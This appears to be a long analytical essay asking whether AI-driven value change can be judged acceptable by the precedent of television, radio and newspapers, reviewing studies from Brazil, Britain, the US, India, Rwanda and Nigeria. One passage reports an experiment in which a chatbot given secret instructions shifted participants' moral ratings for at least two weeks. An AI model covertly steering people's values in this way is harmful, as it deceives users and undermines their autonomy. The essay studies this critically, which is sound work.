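# Judging AI-driven value change by the precedent of press, radio and television

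## The question and the four tests

Media-driven value change is a lasting shift in what people want, approve of or think right that comes about through the press, radio or television. Social scientists have measured several such shifts. *Soap Operas and Fertility* (La Ferrara, Chong and Duryea, 2012) found that Brazilian women had fewer children in areas that received Globo, the country's main producer of soap operas. *The Power of TV* (Jensen and Oster, 2009) found that people in rural India reported less acceptance of domestic violence against women after cable television arrived. Many people call such changes progress.

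AI systems may now be changing values too. These are mostly chatbots, programs that answer in ordinary language using large language models trained on large amounts of text. According to Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), 49% of US adults use chatbots, compared with 33% in 2024, when Pew worded the question slightly differently. People also ask chatbots questions that bear on their values. Among users of AI companions, 31% had used one to think through family matters such as whether to have children, and 26% to explore their spiritual, religious or philosophical beliefs, according to Elon University's *Imagining the Digital Future Center reports on ‘The Rise of AI Companions’*.

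Suppose a survey finds that heavy users of AI systems put personal achievement above family obligations more often than other people do. A critic finds this worrying. Someone replies that television also changed what people wanted from family life, and that we call the result progress. This raises the question of whether the favourable verdict on television carries over to AI.

This reply assumes that AI use caused the difference, which the survey cannot establish. People who care a great deal about achievement may take to AI sooner. Real surveys have the same problem. Utah Policy's *Secret Soulmates* reports that young adults who chat with AI romantic companions had poorer communication with their real partners, but the researcher Willoughby left open whether unhappy partners seek out the AI or the AI makes partners less committed. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport*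 (2026) relates people's use of generative AI to their attitudes towards AI, controlling for age, education, income and politics, and comes with the warning that answers from a single point in time cannot separate an effect of use from prior attitudes that lead to use.

### The parity argument

Suppose, though, that AI use did cause the shift. The reply about television is then an argument from precedent, which can be set out as follows:

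1. Television caused a lasting change in what a large population values.
2. That change was acceptable.
3. AI systems have caused a change in values that resembles the television change in every respect that bears on whether such a change is acceptable.
4. Two changes that are alike in all those respects deserve the same verdict.
5. Therefore the AI-driven change is acceptable.

This is the parity argument. A bolder version replaces "acceptable" with "progress" throughout. Premise 4 is a consistency requirement that few people would reject.

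The argument can also be run in reverse. Premises 1, 3 and 4 establish only that the two changes are either both objectionable or both acceptable, so a critic who is sure that the AI-driven change is objectionable can keep all three and conclude that the television change was objectionable too. The critic might complain, for example, that a company altered people's outlook on family life through a product they had taken up for amusement or convenience. Commercial broadcasters did much the same with soap operas, so the critic must either object to them too or explain how the cases differ.

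The direction of the argument depends on which verdict a person holds with more confidence. Most people will be surer that less tolerance of wife-beating is good than they are of any general complaint about chatbots, so for them the argument runs forwards, from the precedent to AI. Smaller families are a harder case, because someone who doubts that television was good for Brazil when it lowered the birth rate has little reason to use that precedent to excuse value change caused by AI.

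So the argument can fail at premise 2, the verdict on the precedent. Readers often get that verdict together with the finding, before they can consider it separately. The National Bureau of Economic Research, a US research organisation, summarised Jensen and Oster's working paper under a headline that was itself a judgement, *Cable Television Raises Women's Status in India* (2007), and called the results "improvements". The two economists measured survey answers and behaviours: attitudes to wife-beating, preference for sons, school enrolment and births. A reader may welcome the change in one of these and have doubts about another.

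The parity argument can also fail at premise 3, the claim of similarity. *Aspirational Affordances of AI* (2025) directly denies the similarity. It argues that books, films and advertisements present the same fixed ideals to everyone, whereas a chatbot adapts its replies to the person, which makes its influence "more potent, but less public". *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) goes further and treats AI persuasion that draws on what is culturally familiar to its audience as different in kind from propaganda and marketing. If either paper is right, a favourable verdict on television doesn't settle the verdict on AI. But both claims are about how the influence works, which matters to the parity argument only if the way television influenced people is part of what made the resulting change acceptable.

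Courts have faced a similar dispute. The Eleventh Circuit, a US federal appeals court, struck down most of a Florida statute on social media, relying on free-speech precedents about traditional media. *Machine Manipulation*, a law review article, disputes the comparison, arguing that platforms edit differently from newspapers and broadcasters because they leave a substantial part of the work to AI. The Supreme Court vacated the ruling in 2024 and sent the case back, so it illustrates the reasoning but does not settle the law.

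### Value change, legitimate influence and disempowerment

Value change is a lasting shift in what a person wants, approves of or thinks right, as distinct from a shift in what the person believes to be true. Suppose a man who has always wanted four children decides to stop at two because he learns that school fees have doubled. His values have stayed the same, since he would go back to his first plan if the fees fell again. His neighbour also wanted four children, but his values have changed. Over some years he has come to think that a family of two is the better life, and cheaper schooling would not change his mind. The term covers whole societies as well as individuals. *Value change*, a glossary entry from IPBES, the intergovernmental body that assesses biodiversity, includes both shifts between generations and shifts within one person's life.

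The requirement that the shift should last excludes much of what experiments with AI have detected so far. Rahman, Sadek and Desai (2026), in *Deflecting the Value Compass*, asked 200 US adults to write advice on a series of other people's dilemmas. For one dilemma, some participants talked for up to ten minutes with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which had instructions to help them think without recommending anything, while the rest read a fixed text written by AI. The chatbot group then gave more weight to personal goals such as achievement, relative to social ones, than the readers did. By the next dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the gap had almost disappeared. The researchers distinguish the priorities that are active during one decision from a person's underlying ranking of values, which usually changes over years.

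Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, report a more lasting effect. Their 53 participants rated how immoral various acts were on a nine-point scale, such as a manager promoting a relative who performed badly. They then discussed some of the acts with a chatbot that had secret instructions to shift their ratings. When the chatbot argued for leniency, the average rating fell from 7.49 to 7.10 immediately afterwards and was 6.97 two weeks later. It argued for strictness with only 26 participants, and the average rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then to 4.67 over the same period.

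The design calls for some caution. The chatbot pushed high ratings down and low ratings up, and extreme answers tend to drift towards the middle anyway when people are asked again. The researchers report that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation. The ratings also concerned particular acts, and a person can judge one manager more gently without caring less about fairness. Two weeks is a short time, too. Teng and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the effect would last months or years, whereas Jensen and Oster followed the same individuals in India for three years.

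Influence is legitimate if it works in an acceptable way, whatever values it leaves people with. A woman gives up meat after a year of arguments with her sister, who states her reasons openly and drops the subject when asked. This influence is legitimate, and it would be equally legitimate if the same kind of argument had persuaded a vegetarian to eat meat again. If the sister had invented a health scare instead, the influence would be illegitimate even if giving up meat was the right thing to do. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) lists considerations relevant to such cases, including whether people know that someone is influencing them and whether they expect influence in that setting. Awareness comes in degrees, since a person may know that an advertisement is meant to persuade her but not know how it affects her.

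People are disempowered when they lose the ability to steer the systems that shape their lives, including culture. For example, a town's residents might present the programmes on the local radio station and elect its board, until a distant company buys the station and replaces them with an automatic playlist. Listeners may like the music better, but they have lost their say over what the town hears, and they have no board to complain to if the playlist turns bad. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that something similar could happen to culture as a whole once it no longer depends on human participation.

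### Four tests of a value change

Anyone who calls a value change acceptable is applying some standard, often without naming it. Four are in common use, and they can lead to different conclusions about the same case.

The outcome test is whether the new values are better than the old. It is the quickest way to reach a favourable verdict on the change in the Indian study, since hardly anyone will defend wife-beating, but it requires ranking values, and the people concerned may not agree on the ranking.

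The endorsement test is whether the people who changed approve of the change on reflection. *Who's in Charge* (2026), a study of conversations between people and chatbots, uses a version of this test in its rubric. If a user thinks over the AI's perspective and feels that the new view is authentically her own, her values do not count as distorted, even if her position has changed. The test's weakness is that people judge the change with the values it gave them, so they would also approve if the influence had been thorough enough.

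The process test asks how the change came about, above all whether people directed it and could stop it. Whether users of AI-driven media have such control is disputed. A common view is that they have little or no control over how automated systems influence them. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse*, a philosophical paper, gives reasons to doubt this, based on evidence about the effectiveness of targeted advertising and research on attention.

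The control test is whether the society affected could still notice the change, contest it and reverse it. A change can pass the process test and fail this one, because each person may choose freely while nobody can still correct the overall result. Benn and Lazar (2021) give a reason to keep the two tests separate. In *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, they argue that the objections that automated influence invades privacy, exploits people and manipulates them each have more force as complaints about social structure than about single interactions.

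The choice of test also determines what premise 3 of the parity argument must establish. If television's effect was acceptable because it led to good values, an AI-driven change is similar only if it leads to comparably good values, and any likeness between a soap opera and a chatbot is irrelevant. If the effect was acceptable because viewers could argue about the programmes and switch them off, that likeness matters a great deal. Someone who approves of television's effect because of its results and then defends AI as just another medium has switched tests, so the conclusion does not follow.

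### Staggered rollout

Most of the evidence that television changed values comes from its staggered rollout, which brought it to different places at different times. Suppose the share of people who tolerate wife-beating falls from 60% to 48% in one village in the year cable arrives, and from 60% to 56% in a similar village still without cable. The first village would probably have seen the same four-point fall without cable, so the estimated effect of cable is the remaining eight percentage points. This estimate is valid only if attitudes in the two villages would otherwise have changed by the same amount. It is wrong if cable companies went first to places where attitudes were already changing faster.

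Goodman-Bacon (2018) showed in *Difference-in-Differences with Variation in Treatment Timing* that when places get a medium at different times, the usual estimate of its effect is a weighted average of every possible comparison between two groups over two periods. Some of those comparisons use places that already have the medium as the control group for places that get it later, as a teaching page by QuaRCS Lab explains. If the medium is still changing the early places, the estimate can be too small or even have the wrong sign.

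Chatbots reached much of the world at nearly the same time, so researchers have few places without them to use for comparison. The evidence on AI therefore comes mostly from short experiments and surveys, and a parity argument seldom has the same kind of evidence for AI as for earlier media.

### The order of the judgement

A person who wants to judge a parity argument should first establish what the earlier medium changed, by how much and for whom. The second step is to choose the right precedent, since a chatbot instructed to persuade may have more in common with a broadcast made to persuade than with a soap opera made to entertain. The third is to identify the standard behind the word "progress", which has to come before any comparison between AI and the older media because it determines which differences count. The comparison then covers how the influence works on an individual and how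 audiences and media shape each other over time, including who can still change course. Only after these steps can the person reach a verdict on a particular shift in values and say how much of that verdict rests on the precedent.

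## Checking what the press and television changed

The parity argument starts from the factual claim that television caused a lasting change in what a large population values. Economists have tried to measure such changes in several countries, and the strength of their evidence varies a good deal. Most of it consists of birth counts. An exception is the study of cable television in India by Jensen and Oster, who asked women what they thought acceptable. Other researchers have since questioned their findings about these attitudes.

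### Soap operas and births in Brazil

Brazil's total fertility rate, the number of children a woman would have over her life at a given year's birth rates, fell from 6.3 in 1960 to 2.3 in 2000. The government never adopted a policy of population control, and for part of that time the law banned advertising contraceptives. Meanwhile, the share of households with a television rose from 8% in 1970 to 81% in 1991.

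The most-watched programmes were the evening soap operas, or novelas, of Rede Globo, a network that began in 1965 and grew with the support of the military government. The families in them were small. La Ferrara and colleagues looked at the main female characters in novelas broadcast between 1965 and 1999 and found that, of those under fifty, 72% had no children and 21% had one. The novelas did not argue for birth control. Their families were small partly because a plot built around four or five families has no room for large ones.

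To find out whether the programmes affected births, La Ferrara and colleagues obtained the location, range and starting year of Globo's transmitters. From these they worked out which of 3,659 areas could receive the signal in each census year. Four areas could in 1970, 1,300 in 1980 and 3,147 in 1991. In the 2008 working paper that preceded their journal article, they estimated an equation of this form:

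births (area, year) = β × Globo (area, year) + controls + area effect + year effect + error

Births is the average number of live births that women aged 15 to 49 had had. The Globo term is 1 if the area received the signal that year and 0 otherwise. The controls cover schooling, wealth, marriage, religion and the number of doctors and nurses. The area effect accounts for whatever stayed constant about a place, such as its distance from Rio, and the year effect accounts for whatever changed across the whole country. The coefficient β is then the extra change in births in areas that gained the signal.

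With an adjustment for the national trend alone, areas with Globo had 0.29 fewer births per woman than areas without it. Adding the area effects and the controls shrank the difference to 0.027, or 27 fewer births per 1,000 women. Most of the 0.29 gap therefore arose because Globo first reached places that were richer and already had smaller families.

Over the same two decades the average fell from 2.98 births per woman to 2.36, so an effect of 0.027 is about 4% of the fall. The effect also seems to have grown over time. Each additional year of coverage was associated with another 0.009 fewer births per woman, and at that pace ten years of coverage would account for about a seventh of the fall. If it did grow, the pooled figure of 0.027 may be too small, because of the weakness Goodman-Bacon identified in such estimates. Even so, television explains a modest part of the fall in Brazil's fertility,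 and La Ferrara and colleagues note that rising education accounts for a large share.

They also followed births year by year, using the ages of the children living with each woman in a 1991 census sample to work out when she had given birth. About 100 in every 1,000 women gave birth in a typical year, and Globo coverage lowered that number by six. Two more years of schooling were associated with a reduction of the same size.

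The effect varied with age and schooling. Women under 25 showed no clear change. Births fell by about 11 per 1,000 women a year among those aged 25 to 34, from a base of 136, and by between six and seven among those aged 35 to 44, from a base of 58. So women stopped having children sooner rather than starting families later. The effect was largest among the least educated. For women with no schooling the estimate is 13 fewer births per 1,000 a year, and it shrinks with each year of schooling until it disappears at about eight years.

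These findings depend on Globo not having expanded into places where births were about to fall anyway. La Ferrara and colleagues give several reasons to think it did not. Governments handed out broadcasting licences largely as political favours, which had no obvious link to local birth rates. After allowing for fixed differences between areas, the researchers found that neither earlier fertility levels nor earlier changes in them predicted where Globo would arrive. Women over 45, who had mostly finished having children, showed no significant effect. Among women who had moved, those who came from areas with Globo coverage had about five fewer births per 1,000 a year, which makes it less likely that conditions in their new area explain the result.

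A further check does not rule out that births were already lower, for some other reason, in areas that were about to get Globo. The researchers took areas without Globo and tested whether those that would receive it by the next census already had fewer births. They counted the check as passed because the result was not statistically significant. But the estimate was 0.042 fewer births per woman, which is larger than the estimated effect of actual coverage, and its margin of error is wide.

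Children's names provide some evidence on whether the novelas or television in general made the difference. In a random sample of 366 areas, the researchers compared the twenty most common names of children born around 1994 with the names of that year's main novela characters. At least one name matched in 33% of the areas with Globo and in 8.5% of the others. Parents were evidently paying attention to the characters.

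The other piece of evidence is a comparison with SBT, a rival network that began in 1980 and relied heavily on imported programmes, including Mexican and American soap operas. Its arrival had no statistically significant effect on births, and La Ferrara and colleagues suggest that viewers identified more readily with Brazilian characters. They rightly call this evidence only suggestive. In areas without Globo, the estimate for SBT was about five fewer births per 1,000 women a year, close to Globo's six, but too few of these areas had SBT to distinguish that estimate from either zero or Globo's.

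### Newspapers and births in Britain

Newspapers may have had a similar effect a century earlier, through news rather than fiction. In England and Wales the birth rate began to fall sharply in 1877, in every region at once, in both town and country. Slow changes such as the growing value of schooling do not easily explain such a sudden fall. *Culture and the Historical Fertility Transition* (Beach and Hanlon, 2021) attributes it to the widely reported trial that year of Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant for publishing a book on contraception.

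Charles Bradlaugh and Annie Besant, who campaigned against religion and censorship, republished *The Fruits of Philosophy* by the American doctor Charles Knowlton. The book argued that couples had a moral right to choose the size of their family and gave basic advice on contraception. To provoke a prosecution, they told the police when and where they would sell it. In June 1877 a jury found them guilty of publishing a book that would corrupt public morals, but a higher court overturned the verdict on a technicality the next year. Newspapers that had kept away from the subject now reported the arguments at length. The *Exeter and Plymouth Gazette* complained of "moral ordure" on "the breakfast table of thousands of English families".

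News of the trial reached the whole country within weeks, so Beach and Hanlon could not compare places that heard it early with places that heard it late. Instead, they used an 1895 directory to identify 98 districts outside London where a new newspaper had opened shortly before the trial (1875 to 1877) or shortly after it (1878 to 1880). They assumed that, in so short a period, the exact year a town got its paper was largely a matter of chance. People in the earlier group of districts would have read more about the trial, and in digitised newspapers a new paper added about ten articles on it.

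Births then fell further in the districts whose newspaper had opened in time. Each such newspaper was associated with 2.7 fewer births a year per 1,000 women aged 15 to 50, comparing the five years after the trial with the five years before. Without controls for marriage, mortality, occupations and other local conditions, the figure was 4.5. Beach and Hanlon repeated the analysis treating each year from 1872 to 1882 in turn as the year of the trial, and only 1877 and 1878 produced a clear effect. This is evidence against the idea that a new newspaper lowers births whatever it prints.

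The 2.7 figure is the gap between districts where people read more about the trial and districts where they read less. It does not measure the trial's effect on the whole country, since people everywhere heard about it from older newspapers, pamphlets, lectures and neighbours. From 1883 to 1887 the gap was a little smaller and no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. Beach and Hanlon take this as a sign that the new attitude had spread to the other districts. It could also mean that the effect of reading about the trial was wearing off, and the district figures alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

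Evidence from abroad suggests that the change spread through cultural ties. In Canada, English-speaking women had fewer children after 1877 relative to French-speaking women in the same counties. The estimate most comparable with other countries is about five fewer births a year per 1,000 women. In the United States, married women with two British-born parents had about three fewer than married women whose parents came from elsewhere in Europe. In South Africa, families of British descent also had fewer children relative to families of Dutch descent, though that result is less robust. Beach and Hanlon searched a large archive of French-language newspapers in Quebec and found no reports of the trial, although the same papers covered Bradlaugh's refusal to take the parliamentary oath in the 1880s.

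These comparisons are good evidence that culture mattered, because the groups lived under the same laws and in the same economy. They are weaker evidence that the trial mattered, since any other event that affected people of British origin in 1877 would have left the same pattern. The researchers' claims also became more cautious. *Censorship, Family Planning, and the Historical Fertility Transition* (Beach and Hanlon, 2019), the first version of the work, described a "causal relationship" between the publicity and the fall in births. By 2021 they called the trial "a plausible catalyst".

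### A programme that reached everyone at once

The MTV series *16 and Pregnant* began airing across the United States in 2009. Teenage births were already falling, and they fell quickly in the following months. In a well-known 2015 article, the economists Melissa Kearney and Phillip Levine concluded that the series and its spin-offs reduced teenage births by 4.3% between July 2009 and December 2010, about a quarter of the decline in that period.

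No region got the programme early, so Kearney and Levine compared markets by MTV's overall audience among young people in the year before the series began. They did not use the show's own audience because interest in the show might depend on how common teenage pregnancy was in a place. Markets with many MTV viewers would see more of the new show, so if births fell faster there after its launch, the show was the likely cause. This works only if births in the two kinds of market would otherwise have fallen at the same pace.

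In *A Cautionary Tale of Evaluating Identifying Assumptions*, Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner (2018) argued that, without MTV's *16 and Pregnant*, teenage births would not have followed the same trend in markets with many young MTV viewers as in markets with few. Non-Hispanic Black women made up 7.6% of the female population in the quarter of markets with the fewest young MTV viewers and 20.3% in the quarter with the most. Between 2005 and 2010, teenage births fell by 1.9% a year among non-Hispanic white women, 2.9% among non-Hispanic Black women and 6.3% among Hispanic women, and the 2008 recession seems to have widened such differences. When Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner let the trend in births vary with a market's racial make-up and unemployment rate, the estimated effect of the show shrank to about a tenth and was no longer statistically significant.

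They also pretended that the show had begun on each of eleven earlier dates. For nine of these dates, births fell by a statistically significantly larger amount in the markets with many MTV viewers. An estimate that shows an effect before the show existed is probably picking up something else. The critics add that none of the nine results remains significant after a strict correction for running eleven tests, so this evidence is weaker than it first appears.

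Kearney and Levine stood by their result. The critics had reproduced every figure in the original article, as Kearney and Levine (2016) pointed out, so the disagreement is about method, not calculation errors. In a second reply, *A Comment on Jaeger, Joyce, and Kaestner (2018)*, Kearney and Levine (2018) objected that the added trends overlap so much with MTV viewing that they would absorb a real effect along with a false one. They noted that births among white teenagers had followed parallel paths before 2009, and that the estimated effect for this group was significant. Their own test with a false starting date in early 2008 gave 1.3% fewer births per point of MTV ratings, compared with 3.6% for the real date. The 1.3% estimate is not statistically different from zero, but its margin of error also includes 3.6%.

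The two sides also differ over how to treat the years before 2005, when births in the two kinds of market followed a curve. Kearney and Levine said that a model should allow for the curve. They pointed to an earlier draft by the critics that did so and still found the show's effect at the true date. They conceded that their case would be stronger if no test with a false date had failed.

Prompted by this exchange, *The Promise and Pitfalls of Differences-in-Differences* argues more generally that a study of this kind should explain why the groups started at different levels and why that would not affect their later trends. Similar trends beforehand are only suggestive evidence. By that standard, the effect of *16 and Pregnant* remains unproven, and it would be unwise to rest a parity argument on it. Research on chatbots faces the same difficulty because they also spread almost everywhere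 at once.

### From births to values

Births can fall without a change in values, as the example of the man deterred by school fees showed. Vilmar Faria and Joseph Potter, whose sociological work La Ferrara and colleagues drew on, suggested that television may have given Brazilians a preference for fewer children and also made them more sensitive to what children cost them. Only the first of these effects would be a change in values.

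The Brazilian census cannot separate these possibilities, because it contains no questions about attitudes. The children's names do not help much either. They show that parents watched the novelas and liked some of the characters, but a mother can name a child after a childless heroine without wanting a smaller family herself. Some smaller studies looked at attitudes more directly. The anthropologist Conrad Kottak reported in 1990 that people in isolated parts of Brazil had moved towards more liberal views of women's place at work and in relationships after television arrived. But Jensen and Oster say that this literature in general relies on interviews and case studies, not random samples.

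The British case comes closer to showing a change in values, although no one surveyed Victorian couples. Beach and Hanlon transcribed nearly 500 newspaper articles about the trial and found that, apart from reporting the proceedings, they dealt mainly with whether it was moral to limit one's family. The newspapers never explained methods of contraception. If reading them changed behaviour, it was most likely because some couples came to see as permissible what they had thought sinful. However, the publicity also sold books that did explain methods, including Besant's own *The Law of Population*, which sold 175,000 copies by 1891. Some couples may already have approved of contraception and lacked only instructions.

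For the United States, Kearney and Levine offered messages on Twitter as a sign of changed attitudes. They quoted the typical sentiment as "watching 16 and Pregnant makes me want to take birth control". That describes what someone wants, but people who post about a programme are not a representative sample of teenagers, and a wish expressed during an episode may not last. Jaeger, Joyce and Kaestner, in *Tweet Sixteen and Pregnant*, found that the show's link with relevant tweets and searches was statistically insignificant or even negative once they included periods without new episodes.

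### Cable television and attitudes in rural India

Jensen and Oster could study values directly because they had a survey in which interviewers spoke to the same women in 2001, 2002 and 2003. It covered 2,700 households in 180 places, mostly villages, in four Indian states and Delhi. Each household included someone aged 50 or over, and interviewers spoke to all the women aged 15 or older. During those years 21 of the villages got cable television for the first time, usually because a local entrepreneur bought a satellite dish and charged neighbours for a connection. The popular channels showed soap operas about wealthy urban families, in which women often had jobs, handled money and had few children.

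The researchers compared the women in the 21 villages with the rest. Their questions concerned different kinds of things:

- Two sets of questions were about values. Women said whether it was acceptable for a husband to beat his wife in each of six situations, such as when she neglects the children, and whether they wanted their next child to be a boy.
- Questions about autonomy were mostly about circumstances. Women said who decided on health care and large purchases, and whether they needed permission to go to the market. A woman's answers can change because her husband has changed.
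- Pregnancies and school enrolment were behaviour.

After cable arrived, women approved of a husband beating his wife in fewer situations and were less likely to prefer a son. They also reported more autonomy. More girls were in school, though boys' enrolment did not rise, and women had fewer births, mainly because they left longer gaps between children. Within two years of cable's arrival, 45% to 70% of the difference between rural and urban areas on these measures had disappeared. Some effects were about as large as the difference associated with five more years of schooling. Jensen and Oster checked whether attitudes had already been changing faster in villages that were about to get cable, and found that changes between the first two survey rounds did not predict which villages would get it before the third.

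The change was strikingly fast, which is also a reason for caution. The survey ran for three years, but the average village had had cable for only six or seven months when the interviewers returned. Jensen and Oster cite research from Brazil, including Kottak's, which found that people respond most intensely to television in its first years. The Indian survey may have caught the effect near its peak. It is good evidence of a quick shift, but we can learn little from it about whether the shift lasted.

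*TV, female empowerment and demographic change in rural India* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2014) examines Jensen and Oster's study in detail, and *All You Need is Cable TV?* (Iversen and Palmer-Jones, 2018) is a shorter version published in a journal. Jensen and Oster supplied their data and code and commented on the work. Their unmodified code reproduced most of the original results exactly, but Iversen and Palmer-Jones found problems with how the measures had been constructed.

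The most serious problem concerns the questions about wife-beating. The original study described one of the six situations as the wife's family failing to hand over expected jewellery or other goods, but the interviewers had asked about a wife who took household money and misused it or spent it on herself. The survey team had changed the question because of press coverage of an alleged dowry murder. Answers to this question also changed the most with cable, while answers to three of the other five did not change at all. When Iversen and Palmer-Jones left out the misdescribed question, the effect on tolerance of beating became smaller and only marginally significant.

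The substitute question still asks whether a husband may beat his wife, so a defender of the original finding could reasonably argue that a fall in approval is still a fall in tolerance. But this narrows the claim. Women became less willing to excuse beating for one particular offence, and there is much less sign that they changed their view of beating in general. The critics also tried a stricter measure, which counts a woman as having changed only if she comes to reject beating in every situation. By that measure cable had no effect.

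The remaining results held up unevenly. The effect on autonomy survived when the critics used the original index, but the results were more mixed when they separated a woman's freedom to decide for herself from her household duties. A woman who does all the shopping alone may do so because her husband doesn't help. The 2014 report concluded that the preference for sons "may be unrelated to cable TV". The critics also found errors in how the school data were constructed. They warned that because so few villages gained cable, the survey had low statistical power, meaning a poor chance of detecting a real effect of the expected size. When power is low, a larger share of the significant results will be false alarms.

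They also found that cable had no effect on women without any schooling, who made up 54% of those surveyed. Jensen and Oster's 2007 working paper had reported larger effects on more educated women but, according to Iversen and Palmer-Jones, did not mention that the effect on uneducated women was practically zero. The first premise of the parity argument is about a large population, but in these villages any change occurred among a minority.

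The Indian result also contradicts the Brazilian one. In Brazil, the effect on births was largest among women with the least schooling, which La Ferrara and colleagues thought made sense because such women have few other sources of ideas about how to live. On that reasoning, uneducated Indian women should have changed the most. Perhaps they found the programmes harder to follow or had less power to act on them, or perhaps births and opinions respond differently. Neither team tested these explanations against each other. The disagreement is a reason not to assume that television has one typical effect on poor or uneducated people that could be compared with AI's.

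Jensen and Oster acknowledge that television may have changed only what the women thought the interviewer wanted to hear. They reply that births and school enrolment also changed, and that these are harder to misreport. This supports the claim that something real happened in the villages, but it does not show that the women's answers about beating were sincere. The reply also depends partly on the enrolment figures, which the critics dispute.

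### The researchers' words for the changes

Some of these researchers use approving or disapproving words for what they measured. Jensen and Oster go furthest. The abstract of their working paper, like the NBER summary, uses the word "improvements", and they write of places with "initially worse attitudes towards women". Even if women only changed their answers, Jensen and Oster write, this "still may represent progress", because a new idea of the correct attitude seems a necessary step towards better treatment. Iversen and Palmer-Jones call the effects that the original study claims "beneficent". They dispute the size of these effects and who experienced them, but not that less tolerance of wife-beating is good.

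The evaluation is less obvious in the British case because it is expressed as economic theory. Beach and Hanlon argue that Victorian norms had kept families away from "otherwise-optimal low fertility levels". On this view, a couple with eight children had been making an economic mistake, and the trial released them from it. A couple who considered a large family a blessing would not have called it a mistake. None of the researchers says what test supports such a verdict.

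Kearney and Levine treated reducing teenage births as already a goal of policy. In a passage that Jaeger and colleagues quote, they compared the show to a social media campaign and described it as an addition to existing measures against teenage pregnancy. La Ferrara and colleagues do not call smaller families an improvement, but they conclude that programmes fitted to the local culture could reach very large numbers of people cheaply, and that policymakers could use them to convey messages about HIV prevention, children's education and the rights of minorities. The novelas had carried no such message about family size, whereas the programmes La Ferrara and colleagues recommend would set out to change their viewers.

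## Choosing the comparison: broadcasts meant to persuade

Some broadcasters have tried to change their audience, either to reconcile neighbours or to turn them against each other, whereas Globo's scriptwriters did not set out to make Brazilian families smaller. These deliberate efforts bear on the parity argument because people also instruct AI systems to persuade, as Teng and colleagues did with the chatbots in their experiment on moral ratings. The verdict on such a system depends heavily on whether it is compared to a programme that nearly everyone admires or one that nearly everyone abhors.

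### A reconciliation drama in Rwanda

War and genocide killed more than 10% of Rwanda's people, and 75% of its Tutsi minority, in three months of 1994. Ten years later, survivors, returned refugees and accused killers were living side by side, and the non-governmental organisation LaBenevolencija produced a radio soap opera, *Musekeweya* (*New Dawn*), to ease the mistrust between them. The programme is an example of edutainment, a genre based on the idea that a programme can entertain and teach people at once, as VoxDev's *The power of edutainment* explains.

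The story is about two fictional communities that stand for the Hutu majority and the Tutsi, because the authorities would have censored any direct mention of ethnicity. Land runs short, the government favours one community, and an attack on the richer one leaves people dead, traumatised or forced to flee. A boy and a girl from opposite sides fall in love and start a youth coalition for peace, defying leaders who want war.

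The programme tried to influence listeners in two ways. Some characters, such as a wise man who explained to community leaders where violence comes from, stated its lessons outright. Others set an example. They lived like ordinary rural Rwandans, quoted familiar proverbs and dealt with familiar problems, so that listeners could pick up social norms, the shared ideas of what people like themselves do and ought to do.

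Paluck (2009), in *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, tested the two kinds of influence separately. She chose twelve communities, including two of genocide survivors and two of the small Twa minority, and matched them into six similar pairs. She randomly assigned one community in each pair to hear *New Dawn* and the other to hear a soap opera about reproductive health and AIDS. Forty adults took part in each community, 480 in all. Every month for a year, research assistants played four twenty-minute episodes to each group on a portable stereo, since Rwandans usually listen to the radio together.

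The lessons had almost no effect. *New Dawn* listeners and health listeners gave nearly the same answers about how violence starts and what trauma is. Where they differed, the effect was the opposite of what the programme intended. *New Dawn* listeners were less likely to think that traumatised people can recover. In group discussions they also blamed violence on evil people more often (17.4% against 4.9%), although the programme taught that average people become violent through ordinary psychological processes. Paluck suspects that people resist lessons about events they have lived through. The programme taught that mass violence builds up gradually, but one participant remembered that "it fell upon us like a sudden rain".

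The examples worked better. *New Dawn* listeners were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and should talk about traumatic experiences, and less likely to call it naive to trust others. They were also less likely to advise their children to marry within their own region, religion or ethnic group. After a year of the programme, someone who would otherwise have had a 50% chance of giving that advice had roughly a 40% chance. But listeners were no more likely than the others to believe that intermarriage brings peace.

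Behaviour changed too. At a farewell party, researchers gave each community a stereo with recordings of the programme, and observers noted how people decided to share it. In the health groups, someone would typically propose giving it to the local authority, and the rest would agree. In the *New Dawn* groups, someone usually objected, for example by proposing that the listeners look after it together. The observers counted one dissenting proposal in the six health communities and seven in the six *New Dawn* communities. They also counted one and seven remarks, respectively, about the group's ability to cooperate. Twelve discussions is a small sample, but Paluck calculates only a 2% probability that such differences would arise by chance.

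Paluck sums up the results as a change in perceived norms without a change in personal beliefs. But most of the beliefs she asked about were factual, while several of the norms concerned how people ought to behave. Someone who comes to think that she should speak up when she disagrees has changed her view of what is right. In the trial, the programme therefore changed values somewhat and factual beliefs very little. It made no difference to answers on the one moral question among the beliefs, which was whether bystanders share responsibility for wrongs they do nothing to stop.

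The interviews took place at the end of the year of listening, so the trial could not show whether the new norms would last. Nor could it separate the effect of the broadcast from the effect of hearing it in a group, where listeners also learn what their neighbours think of the characters.

### Television and domestic violence in Nigeria

A larger trial measured attitudes eight months after people had watched *Shuga*, a television drama produced by the MTV Staying Alive Foundation that is mainly about HIV. A subplot in the third season, filmed in Nigeria, follows Malaika, a university student whose jealous husband, Nii, wants a child before she has finished her studies. She secretly takes contraceptives, and he beats her when he finds out.

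For *Entertainment, Education, and Attitudes Toward Domestic Violence* (2019), Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco set up 80 screening centres in seven towns in south-west Nigeria. They invited people aged 18 to 25 who lived within ten minutes' walk, and selected 63 at each centre, half of them women, for two screenings a week apart. Audiences at 54 randomly chosen centres saw all eight episodes of *Shuga*, while those at the other 26 saw a different series. Before the screenings and again eight months later, the researchers asked everyone whether a husband is justified in forcing his wife to have sex, and whether he is justified in beating her in each of seven situations, such as when she burns the food or refuses to have another child.

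Among men who had seen the other series, about 26% accepted violence in at least one of the eight cases. *Shuga* lowered that share by six percentage points, or about a fifth, and cut the number of cases in which men accepted violence by about a quarter. It had no effect on women, who had been about as likely as men to accept violence. Across the whole sample, the fall was not statistically significant.

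A result that appears in half a sample but not in the whole deserves caution. In a rough comparison using their margins of error, the estimates for men and women differ by just less than conventional significance requires. If the difference is real, it matters for the Indian evidence, because Jensen and Oster asked only women about their attitudes and would have missed any change among husbands.

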